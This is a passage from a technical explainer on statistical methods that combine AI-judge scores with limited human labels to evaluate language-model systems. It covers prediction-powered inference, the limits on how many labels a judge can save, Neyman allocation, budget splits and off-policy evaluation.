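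The company also has to define the groups without looking at the labels. If it searches for the topics on which the accountant and the judge disagree most and builds groups around them, that search is part of the training. Rewriting the judge's prompt to fit the labels is part of the training too. If engineers rewrite it until the judge agrees with the accountant on the 500 labelled responses, the judge's errors will be smaller on those responses than on the other 9,500. It's easier to tune the prompt on a separate set of labels than to repeat the rewriting for every fold. Likewise, in the cash-payment study, Chernozhukov and colleagues put five participants' outcomes in Claude's prompt as worked examples and left those participants out of the analysis.

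## How much is gained over averaging the labels

The plain average of the tax assistant's 500 oracle labels has a standard error of 0.021. Adding the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 responses reduces it to 0.017. The company could also have reached 0.017 by buying more labels, so a natural measure of the gain is the number of extra labels it would have needed.

### The variance ratio

Under uniform labelling, every response has the same propensity, b, and the variance formula for the ideal predictor becomes

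N × variance = Var(m(W)) + E[Var(Y | W)] / b.

The labelled mean averages n = bN labels, so N times its variance is Var(Y)/b. Let R² be Var(m(W))/Var(Y), the share of the label's variance that the predictor explains. The unexplained share is 1 − R², and dividing the first variance by the second gives

variance ratio = bR² + (1 − R²) = 1 − (1 − b)R².

In the running example, R² is 0.0864/0.2244 = 0.385, and the ratio is 1 − 0.95 × 0.385 = 0.634. The variance of a plain average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so 500 labels with the judge give the same precision as 500/0.634, or about 790, without it. Alternatively, the company could match the precision of a plain average of 500 labels by buying 314 and using the judge.

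R² is also the squared correlation between the ideal predictor and the label. The table shows the gain for several correlations when the company labels 500 of 10,000 responses.

| Correlation | R² | Variance ratio | 500 labels do the work of | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.915 | 547 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.763 | 656 | 13% |
| 0.62 (running example) | 0.385 | 0.634 | 788 | 20% |
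| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.535 | 935 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.231 | 2,169 | 52% |

A moderate correlation helps little because the formula squares it. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge explains a quarter of the variance, and only the accountant's labels carry information about the rest. The interval's width depends on the square root of the variance ratio, so it shrinks proportionally less than the variance does. Halving the width requires a correlation of about 0.89.

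Scoring more responses doesn't help much either. However many responses the judge scores, an estimate from n labels can't be more precise than an average of n/(1 − R²) labels. For the tax assistant, that limit is 813 labels, and going from 10,000 judged responses to a million would add the equivalent of only 25 labels.

Some of the label's variance may be impossible to predict. If Y is the verdict of an accountant picked at random from a pool, R² can't exceed the correlation between two accountants' verdicts on the same response. If that correlation is 0.5, even a flawless judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

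### The factor-of-two limit

The rate at which a judge agrees with human raters, which evaluators often report, is a poor guide to the gain. Suppose a policy's true value is 0.9 and a "judge" passes 90% of its responses at random. It agrees with the accountant on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, the same rate as in the running example, and its average pass rate is exactly right. But R² is zero, so it saves no labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

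Their main result is a limit on how much any correction method can gain. They assume that the label and the judge's verdict are both 0 or 1, that labelling is uniform, and that the estimator uses only the labels and verdicts. Three unknown numbers describe the problem: the policy value, the share of good responses that the judge passes, and the share of bad ones that it fails. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ. So no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − R²), whatever the sample size.

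The remaining step is to find out how large R² can be. Dorner and colleagues have a short argument for this that also covers judges with graded scores. Let m(W) be the true chance that the accountant accepts a response with features W, and suppose we guess each verdict at random, guessing "accept" with probability m(W). The guess is wrong with probability 2 × m(W) × (1 − m(W)). Call the average of this error rate D. The unexplained variance of the label is the average of m(W) × (1 − m(W)), which is D/2, and the total variance is V(1 − V). So

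1 − R² = D / (2V(1 − V)).

If the judge is no better at its task than the policy is at its own, D is at least 1 − V, the policy's failure rate. Then 1 − R² is at least 1/(2V), which is at least one half, so R² is at most one half and the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. For a pass-or-fail judge, the same limit holds if its plain agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than V. The effective number of labels nearly doubles only when the policy is almost always right and the judge never passes a bad response.

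Comparing the agreement rate with V makes most sense for questions with two possible answers, where the judge marks a response by comparing it with its own answer. The agreement rate is then the judge's accuracy, and V is the policy's. If the policy also correctly answers every question that the judge does, the limit is much lower, 1.125. Whenever such a policy is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and marks the response correct.

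The factor-of-two limit does not apply to the tax assistant's judge, because the judge agrees with the accountant on 82% of responses, which is higher than the V of 0.66. In a more general version of the theorem, the limit is 2/ε when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, with ε no greater than 1. Here ε is 0.18/0.34 = 0.53 and the limit is 3.8, far above the actual gain of about 1.6.

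But the same judge becomes less useful as the assistant improves. Suppose the true value rises to 0.90 while the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge still agrees with the accountant on 82% of responses, but R² falls from 0.385 to 0.20, and 500 labels combined with the judge's scores are only as precise as about 617 labels averaged alone. Most of the responses the judge fails are now good, so a fail is weaker evidence of a bad response.

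### How large the gain is in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, replacing the answer key with each judge's own answers. The gain stayed below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

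They also used MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' answers and GPT-4 acts as the judge. The gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. The variance ratio explains this result. The paper quotes an 85% agreement rate for the benchmark. If the judge is right that often whichever side won, and a model wins half its comparisons, the correlation is 0.7 and the largest possible gain is 1.96. The theorem doesn't explain the result, because V here is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and these shares average one half across models, well below 85%.

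In another MMLU test, using graded scores instead of plain verdicts raised the gain for every model. The score was the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to the evaluated model's answer. The gain was still below two for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

The gain can exceed this limit when the judge is much stronger than the policy, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. The first case arises when a company deploys a small model to save money and evaluates it with a large one. Adding features such as topic or length to W helps only as far as it makes the predictor more accurate, because the argument about D applies to any predictor of a 0/1 label. The age of the models in these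 tests matters less than it might seem, because the limit depends on how the judge compares with the policy, and a much stronger judge is rarely available for the newest policies.

### When raw PPI loses

Everything so far assumes either a predictor fitted to the labels or PPI++ with the best λ. Raw PPI uses the judge's score without adjustment, so it can do worse than averaging the labels alone.

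The variance increases with the distance from the best slope, so raw PPI (slope 1) is less precise than the labelled mean (slope 0) whenever the best slope is below 0.5. If scores and labels have the same variance, this means a correlation below 0.5. In the running example the best slope is 0.6, so raw PPI is slightly better than the labelled mean, and 500 labels give the precision of about 630. If the assistant's true value rose to 0.90 and the judge's error rates didn't change, the best slope would fall to 0.31, and raw PPI with 500 labels would be only as precise as the labelled mean with about 290. The company would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts, and a still more precise one by multiplying them by 0.31.

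According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, when there are many unlabelled items, raw PPI gives a narrower interval than averaging the labels if the prediction errors vary less than the labels do. Their predictors met this condition in all the applications where they compared the two methods. For six of these, they counted the labels needed to reject a given hypothesis at the 95% level.

| Application | Labels with raw PPI | Labels alone | Ratio |
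|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 | 2.5 |
| Share of spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 | 2.4 |
| Amazon deforestation | 21 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Age and income | 177 | 282 | 1.6 |
| Income and health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 1.2 |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 | 1.2 |

Only the galaxy and deforestation studies estimate a simple average. The predictors were also specialised models, such as AlphaFold for proteins, so the larger ratios aren't a good guide to what a general-purpose language model will save when used as a judge.

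### What tuning costs with few labels

PPI++ was meant to remove this risk, and its original paper said it gives intervals that "always improve on classical intervals". *No Free Lunch* points out that the guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same labels that were too few to give a precise average, and errors in λ add variance.

The paper works out this cost exactly, assuming an unlimited number of judged items. For normally distributed scores and labels with correlation ρ, tuning λ on all n labels gives

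variance ratio = 1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The last term accounts for the error added by tuning λ. PPI++ beats the labelled mean only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2). If the evaluator cross-fits λ with two folds, each λ is estimated from half as many labels, and the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Labels | Break-even correlation, tuning on all labels | Break-even correlation, tuning on halves |
|---|---|---|
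| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The possible loss is small. With a completely useless judge and 50 labels, tuning raises the variance by 2% if the evaluator uses all the labels and by 4% if it uses halves. With 20 labels, the figures are 5% and 11%.

For scores and labels that aren't normally distributed, the paper gives an exact formula for the variance of the version with halves. It is the variance of the labelled mean, minus the gain from the judge, plus the variance added by estimating the covariance between score and label, plus a small term because the two halves depend on each other. The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the two added terms in proportion to 1/n², so large-sample theory leaves out the added terms. For the tax assistant's judge, the formula gives these effective numbers of labels.

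| Actual labels | Raw PPI | PPI++, tuned on halves | PPI++, best λ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 28 | 33 |
| 50 | 64 | 77 | 81 |
| 500 | 636 | 808 | 813 |

With 10 labels, tuning eliminates most of the gain, and the raw verdicts do better. By 50 labels, tuning is clearly worthwhile, and by 500 it reduces the gain very little.

Tuning can need more labels on real data than in the normal case. On the AlphaFold data, the correlation between prediction and label was 0.81, well above every threshold in the table, but tuning on halves beat the labelled mean only with about 20 or more labels, and tuning on all the labels only with about 10 or more.

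Tuning on all the labels usually gave the smaller error in these tests, but it biases the estimate slightly, by about 0.006 for the tax assistant with 20 labels, compared with a standard error of about 0.09. A more serious problem is that the usual standard error treats λ as fixed. The calculated variance of PPI++ is then below that of the labelled mean whenever the sample shows any correlation, even if the true variance is higher. A narrower interval therefore doesn't show the company that the judge helped.

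Using the judge's scores requires some outside reason to think the judge is good enough. *No Free Lunch* suggests writing down plausible ranges for the judge's pass rate and for how often its passes and its fails are correct, then calculating which estimator performs best across those ranges. In the paper's example, no method was best throughout the ranges with 20 labels, but PPI++ was best throughout with 50.

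### Which automatic scores save the most labels

Gao and colleagues measured the share of human labels that dozens of automatic machine translation metrics save, using human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024. They estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems, so each label is the difference between the human scores of two translations of the same text. A metric's saving is the squared correlation between this difference and the difference in the metric's own scores, averaged over all pairs of systems. A saving of 15% means that 85 labelled texts with the metric are as informative as 100 without it, provided there are many unlabelled texts.

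| Translation task | Best metric | Labels saved | Labels saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The best metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, saves almost nothing. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find errors, saved 9% on English to Chinese, half of what the best trained metric saved.

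These savings are modest, partly because differences between systems are harder to predict than individual scores. Averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across the six datasets for individual scores, but only from 0.17 to 0.25 for differences. A metric would therefore usually save more labels in estimating one system's value than in comparing two. Comparisons were still more precise when people rated both systems on the same texts. Using different texts for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

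People usually choose a metric by checking whether it ranks whole systems as human raters do, but this can pick the wrong metric for saving labels. On English to German, COMET-20 came first of 31 metrics on the ranking measure that WMT has recently used, but tenth on labels saved. A metric can rank systems well because its errors on individual texts average out, whereas saving labels requires its scores to correlate with human scores on individual texts. The correlation can even be negative, since a metric that reliably gives worse translations higher scores would save labels too.

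Gao and colleagues also checked the formula by resampling. For each metric, they counted how many fewer labels a test needed to detect the real differences between systems 80% of the time. The correlation across metrics between this count and the predicted saving ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the six datasets.

### When to use the labelled mean

With 20 labels or fewer, or a judge whose correlation with the oracle is around 0.3, the gain is small or uncertain. The labelled mean is better in these cases because it needs no judge, predictor or folds, and anyone can check it with a spreadsheet. The company should choose between the two methods before it sees the estimates, so that it can't pick the more flattering one.

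The judge also adds little if most of the responses have labels. If the accountant had read 9,000 of the 10,000 responses, the variance ratio would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.96. That ratio is for estimating the assistant's average quality on all the questions that customers might ask. If the company only wants the average for these particular 10,000 responses, the ratio is 1 − R², or 0.615, however many have labels. But with 9,000 labels, the standard error of that average would be tiny with either method.

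Judging has to be cheap as well. The 10,000 verdicts add the equivalent of 288 labels, so they are worth buying only if each one, including the cost of generating the response, costs less than 2.9% of a label. With a more expensive judge, the company could score fewer responses. If each score costs a fraction c of a label and the company chooses the best mix for its budget, using the judge beats spending everything on labels only if

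c < (1 − √(1 − R²)) / (1 + √(1 − R²)).

The threshold is 12% in the running example and 2.4% for a correlation of 0.3. Landesberg and Narayan's judge cost about a sixteenth as much as their oracle, GPT-5. At that price, a judge needs a correlation of at least 0.47 to pay for itself.

The labelled mean is valid only under uniform labelling. With propensities of 2% for passed responses and 9.5% for failed ones, it gives 0.444 instead of 0.66. The company can then leave the judge out of the predictor, but still needs it for the weights. The self-normalised weighted average has a standard error of 0.024, against 0.021 for the plain average of a uniform sample. To get a valid plain average from the selective sample, the company would have to equalise the labelling rates by keeping the 120 labels on passed responses and a random 80 of the 380 on failed ones. That would discard 300 labels and raise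 the standard error to 0.033.

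## How many items to label, and which ones

When the company labelled 2% of the passed responses and 9.5% of the failed ones, its estimate was less precise than when it labelled 5% of all responses. It made sense to label failed responses at a higher rate, since the judge makes more mistakes on them, but the difference between the two rates was too large. The variance formula can be used to calculate how large it should be.

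### The best propensities for a fixed number of labels

The propensities affect only one term of the variance, E[Var(Y | W) / e(W)]. Raising e(W) slightly for one kind of item lowers this term by Var(Y | W) / e(W)² per extra label. If that figure is larger for failed responses than for passed ones, the company gains by moving a label from a passed response to a failed one. At the best allocation the figure is the same for every kind of item, so e(W) is proportional to the standard deviation (SD) of the label given W:

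e(W) = b × SD(Y | W) / E[SD(Y | W)].

Survey statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. If the formula gives some items a probability above 1, the company labels all of those and applies the same rule to the rest. If the predictor isn't the ideal one, the company uses the root mean squared residual at each W instead of the standard deviation.

In the running example, the standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.30 for passed responses and √0.21 = 0.46 for failed ones. All four designs below use 500 labels.

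| Design | Passed, labelled | Failed, labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 0.0169 |
| Neyman allocation | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0.0165 |
| In proportion to the judge's error rate | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0174 |
| The earlier selective design | 2% | 9.5% | 0.0192 |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by only about 4%, which is equivalent to adding 23 labels. Labelling in proportion to the judge's error rate is worse than uniform labelling, because the judge is wrong three times as often about failed responses but their standard deviation is only 1.5 times as large.

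Small gains like this are typical for 0/1 labels. If the accountant would accept a share p of some group, the standard deviation in that group is √(p(1 − p)), which stays between 0.3 and 0.5 for any p from 10% to 90%. Kim calculated how many labels unequal labelling saves when the judge predicts one group of items better than another. The saving was barely 2% with R² of 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and up to 12.9% with 0.8 and 0.1. The gain is large only when the judge can identify items whose label is almost certain.

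### Rare harms

This is often possible when the label records a rare harm. Suppose the company wants to know how often the assistant gives advice that would get a customer prosecuted. The company has 100,000 responses and can pay for 1,000 labels. A judge flags 2% of the responses. Of the flagged responses, 30% are harmful, compared with 0.02% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
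| Responses | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Harmful responses | 600 | about 20 |
| Standard deviation of the label | 0.458 | 0.014 |
| Labels under uniform labelling | 20 | 980 |
| Labels under Neyman allocation | 398 | 602 |

The true rate of harm is 0.0062. Uniform labelling uses nearly all the labels on responses that are almost certainly harmless, and its standard error is 0.0021, a third of the true rate. Neyman allocation reduces the standard error to 0.0007. The company would need about 8,300 uniformly drawn labels to match that.

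Even so, Neyman allocation puts 60% of the labels on unflagged responses, because they outnumber flagged ones 49 to 1. If the company put 950 labels on flagged responses and 50 on the rest, the standard error would be 0.0020, almost as large as with uniform labelling.

The weakness of this design is that the 602 unflagged labels have an 89% chance of including no harmful response, since the expected number is 0.12. The unflagged labels then show no variation, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.0005, which is too small because unflagged responses contribute more than half of the true variance. If the company does find a harmful response, its weight of 163 raises the estimate by 0.0016, a quarter of the true rate. Finding none is also compatible with as many as 0.5% of unflagged responses being harmful, or nearly 500 missed responses instead of 20, so the company needs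 an interval designed for rare outcomes.

The company also has to guess the standard deviations before it has any labels. If it assumed that the judge missed nothing, the formula would give unflagged responses a propensity of zero, which violates positivity. The company can protect itself simply by averaging the Neyman propensities with the uniform ones. This would put 209 labels on flagged responses and 791 on the others, and raise the standard error only from 0.0007 to 0.0008. If the judge missed ten times as many harmful responses as the company had assumed, the averaged design would be more precise than the Neyman design, with a standard error of 0.0017 instead of 0.0018.

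### Labelling where the judge seems unsure

Judges often give some indication of confidence, such as a probability or a gap between two scores, which could serve as a guess at the standard deviation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this idea on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses, all from versions of Llama 3, and each response had a reference score between 0 and 1, which served as the oracle label. GPT-5, the judge, scored every response from 0 to 100.

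The study estimated the value of a selection rule instead of a policy's average quality. Many products generate several responses and show the user the one with the highest judge score. The value of this rule is the average oracle label of the responses it picks. The doubly robust estimator needs little change. An item is now a prompt with its four responses, W includes all four judge scores, and Y is the oracle label of the chosen response.

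Landesberg compared the judge's picks with random picks and with perfect ones. *Recovery* is the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves:

recovery = (V_judge − V_random) / (V_perfect − V_random).

Each of the three values has an influence function φ of the usual form. For small errors, a ratio changes almost linearly with its parts, so the influence function of recovery is a weighted combination of the three:

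φ_recovery = [φ_judge − recovery × φ_perfect − (1 − recovery) × φ_random] / (V_perfect − V_random).

With every prompt labelled, recovery was 21%. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Its scores correlated with the oracle labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts generally got good responses, which doesn't help the judge choose between four responses to one prompt.

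Landesberg then hid most of the labels and estimated recovery from a uniform sample of prompts. The last column below shows how wide the intervals would be if they grew in proportion to 1/√b, as they do when an evaluator uses only the labels.

| Prompts labelled | Recovery | 95% interval | Width (points) | Width under 1/√b (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
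| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% | 11.8 | 13.9 |

All four intervals exclude zero, so about 500 labelled prompts were enough to show that the judge was better than chance. That is about 2,000 labels, because finding the best response to a prompt means labelling all four responses. At 10%, the interval was 15% narrower than 1/√b scaling would give. The judge's scores produced this modest gain, which is consistent with the weak correlation within prompts.

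Landesberg next tried to improve on uniform labelling by giving higher propensities to prompts with a small *margin*, the gap between the judge's top two scores. Landesberg compared this with an ideal design based on the actual spread of the four oracle labels, which an evaluator couldn't know in advance. The table gives the variance relative to uniform labelling.

| Prompts labelled | Margin-based | Ideal |
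|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.23 |

The ideal design shows that a good guess at the spread would have helped a lot. Margin-based labelling doubled the variance at 50% because the margin predicted the spread badly. Using the margin for Neyman allocation works only if oracle labels vary more where the margin is small. Here the correlation between margin and spread was +0.16, so the labels varied slightly more where the judge's choice looked clear. Those prompts had low propensities and therefore large weights.

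The margin also carried little information. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two or more responses tied for first place on 99% of prompts. Ties can't fully explain the result, though, because a margin that never varied would lead to uniform labelling and a ratio of 1. Landesberg also checked the spread of the judge's scores for each prompt, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the squared residuals. Landesberg recommends labelling uniformly and using the doubly robust estimator.

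Other measures of uncertainty may work better than the margin. When Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score, or had it score each response five times, the resulting uncertainty had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of consulting the oracle about a prompt, while the margin's correlation was close to zero. But the test was about choosing better responses, and Landesberg didn't check whether using these measures reduces the variance of an estimate.

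### More favourable evidence

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, had more success with the judge's uncertainty. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. The oracle label was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The surrogate score came from a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. If Gemma gave GPT-4 a probability g of winning, they treated g(1 − g) as the expected squared error and set the propensity in proportion to its square root. They took the remaining settings from comparisons between other models.

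This design reached a root mean squared error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that labels alone would have needed. Most of the saving came from the good surrogate score, because labelling at the best fixed rate did almost as well. The uncertainty-based design had a clearer advantage when the team kept only the questions in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's uncertainty, which made the differences between items artificially large. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, its advantage over the fixed rate was again small. A design that knew the true errors often did much better, so the main limitation was again the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

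One remedy is to learn how propensity should depend on uncertainty. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, argue that making propensity strictly proportional to uncertainty works badly when the uncertainty estimates are noisy. They fit a smooth curve from uncertainty to propensity, choosing the one with the lowest estimated variance within the budget. They tested it on chest X-rays, estimating the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between patients over and under 40. Their estimate was as precise as one made without predictions from nearly three times as many labels, and it beat both uniform and proportional labelling. This was a favourable case for choosing carefully which patients to label, since few were under 40 and the odds ratio depends heavily on that group.

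### Stratified labelling as the baseline

Comparing a design with uniform labelling can make the design look better than it is, because a simple alternative already uses the judge's scores. In this alternative, the evaluator sorts the items by score, divides them into groups with similar scores (*strata*), labels the same share of each group, and averages the groups' mean labels, weighted by group size. This is post-stratification with each group's label count fixed in advance.

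Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured what more elaborate methods add to this baseline. They used human preferences from three datasets and human checks on whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They labelled a quarter of the items and usually made ten score groups. Labelling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than the baseline's on the preference data, and more than twice the baseline's for more than half of the question-answering systems.

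With the ten score groups in place, a straight-line correction reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, even when the team used the best possible slope in each group, calculated from all the labels. With slopes estimated from the sample, the error was sometimes slightly higher than the baseline's. Without score groups, correction reduced the error by much more, 5% to 38% on the preference data. Grouping and correction use the same information, so an evaluator who does one well gains little from the other.

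Labelling some groups at higher rates than others can reduce the error, but it is also riskier. The team set each group's share of the labels with a version of Neyman allocation that used the judge's probabilities to estimate the standard deviations. Compared with equal labelling rates, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

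For the system with the largest improvement, human raters gave the same label to every answer within each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels from those groups to others lost no precision. For the system with the largest deterioration, the judge gave every answer in the highest-scoring group a probability near 1 of being supported, but human raters judged only 77% of them supported. The design cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. Artificially making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 cases, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20.

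A pilot study can replace the judge's guess with real labels, though its labels come out of the same budget. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the labels on a pilot and used the results to allocate the rest. For all 19 systems, this did worse than allocating by the judge's probabilities. Averaging the two allocations beat the judge-based one for 17 of the systems, typically by about 7%, but it did so for only one of the eight combinations of preference data and judge. The pilot also distorted the confidence intervals, because its results influenced how much weight its own labels received. Nominal 95% intervals from the averaged allocation contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

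The choice of baseline matters just as much for methods that pick individual items. One of these, RobustASI, beat uniform labelling for 18 of the 19 systems but the stratified average for only four. Lower error for most systems also didn't make it easier to find the best one. With 250 labels per system, equal labelling rates identified the best system 99.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% for rates based on the judge's probabilities.

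Items can also be grouped by features other than the judge's scores. Merad and colleagues used the five application domains of R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations in which experts marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. With 100 labels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, they compared uniform labelling, labelling by the judge's stated confidence, and stratified labelling by domain. After correction using the judge's verdicts, all three methods gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 labels would give without the judge, and stratified labelling did best. As a rule of thumb, they advise having at least 50 labels per group before relying on the usual confidence intervals. Their study had about 20 per group, but its intervals still had the right coverage.

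For the tax assistant, the evidence supports sampling exactly 300 passed and 200 failed responses. Unequal sampling rates make sense when the outcome is rare, or when labels from a similar earlier study show where the judge can be trusted.

### How many labels

The number of labels depends on the size of the difference that the company wants to detect. Suppose it needs to know whether the acceptance rate has moved by 3 points from a fixed target, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a change that large with a test at the 5% level. The standard error must then be at most 0.03/2.80, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The labelled mean would need

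n* = 0.2244 × (2.80 / 0.03)²,

or about 1,960 labels. With the judge, the required number is

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N),

which follows from a formula that Kim gives for planning such studies. With R² = 0.385 and 10,000 judged responses, the company needs about 1,300 labels. Judging more responses can't reduce this below n* × (1 − R²), which is about 1,200. In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 labels and R² is 0.7. The evaluator needs 65 labels with 2,000 judged items, or about 92 with 400.

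Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a similar formula. They also show how to work out R² for a pass-or-fail judge from its published error rates:

R² = V(1 − V) × (share of good responses passed − share of bad responses passed)² / (pass rate × fail rate).

Comparing two prompts takes more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. If the prompts are run on separate sets of 10,000 questions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,830 labels per prompt. If they are run on the same questions and the accountant rates both answers to a question, the formula applies to the difference between the two labels. R² can be much lower for this difference than for individual labels, as Gao and colleagues found with translations.

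R² is usually the least certain input. A pilot with 50 labels and an observed correlation of 0.62 is consistent with an R² from roughly 0.17 to 0.59, so the company could need from about 900 to 1,700 labels. If it bought 1,300 labels and R² turned out to be 0.2, its chance of detecting the change would be 71% instead of 80%. Planning with an R² near the bottom of the range is safer.

### Splitting money between labels and scores

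If the company can also choose how many responses to judge, it needs to divide its budget between scores and labels. With the ideal predictor and uniform labelling, the variance is

Var(m(W)) / N + E[Var(Y | W)] / n.

As before, let c be the price of one judged response as a fraction of the price of a label. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the *square-root law* of Landesberg and Narayan:

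n / N = √( c × E[Var(Y | W)] / Var(m(W)) ).

The best share of responses to label is proportional to the square root of the judge's cost, so a judge that costs a quarter as much halves that share. If judging a response costs 1% as much as labeling it, the best share for the tax assistant is √(0.01 × 0.138/0.0864), or 12.6%. The table compares three ways to spend a budget that would buy 600 labels.

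| Design | Responses judged | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 600 | 0.0193 |
| The original design | 10,000 | 500 | 0.0169 |
| Square-root law | 4,400 | 556 | 0.0164 |

The original design had twice the optimal number of judged responses, but its standard error was only 3% above the minimum, so an approximate split is good enough.

Landesberg and Narayan also give a check for a study already under way. At the best split, the share of the variance that comes from having few labels equals the share of the spending that goes to labels. In their benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from having few labels, but labels took up only 44% of the spending at their prices. Under the law, the best share of prompts to label was 17% instead of 5%. The same money could have bought about 83 labels on 490 prompts, with a variance about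 25% lower. They kept the 5% design because it was cheap and already ranked the policies well.

If one set of labels can serve several policies, the judge must still score a response from each policy on every prompt, so scoring costs more relative to labeling. With five policies, the best share of prompts to label rises by a factor of √5.

The square-root law can also be combined with Neyman allocation. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the best propensities for a fixed budget of money, and with the ideal predictor their result becomes

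e(W) = SD(Y | W) × √( c / Var(m(W)) ),

as long as no propensity exceeds 1. At a price of 1%, the tax company would label 10.2% of passed responses and 15.6% of failed ones.

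## One surrogate predictor for several policies

Suppose the tax company has labelled 500 responses from its current assistant, policy A, and wants to know whether a new prompt, policy B, is better. It would rather reuse those labels than buy another 500. It could collect fresh responses from B, have the judge score them, and apply the surrogate predictor it trained on A's labels. Or it could reweight A's labelled responses to represent the ones B would have given, without collecting any from B. This second approach is called *off-policy evaluation*, and it has its own doubly robust estimator, which is easy to confuse with the one for missing labels.

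### Two meanings of "propensity"

In missing-label problems, "propensity" means the probability, set by the company, that a response gets an oracle label. In off-policy evaluation, it means the probability that policy A gives a particular response to a question.

Off-policy evaluation is simplest when there are few possible responses. Suppose the assistant replies to each question with either a short answer or a link to a guide, chosen at random. Policy A sends the short answer 80% of the time and policy B 20%. In a log of 1,000 replies from A, the accountant accepts 480 of the 800 short answers and 160 of the 200 guides, so A's value is 0.64. B would send short answers a quarter as often as A and guides four times as often, so the company weights the logged short answers by 0.25 and the guides by 4. The estimate of B's value is (0.25 × 480 + 4 × 160)/1,000 = 0.76.

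This is *importance weighting*. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combined it with a predictor of the result, for systems that observe the result only for the option they choose. The combined estimate is doubly robust, with the response probabilities in place of the label propensities. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extended the method to policies that change over time. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves that the estimate is still doubly robust when the analyst has to estimate A's probabilities.

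In the table, p_A and p_B are the probabilities that policies A and B, respectively, give the logged response. The function q predicts the label from the question and the response, and q_B is the average of q over B's possible responses to that question.

| | Missing labels | Off-policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Fresh ones from B | Logged ones from A |
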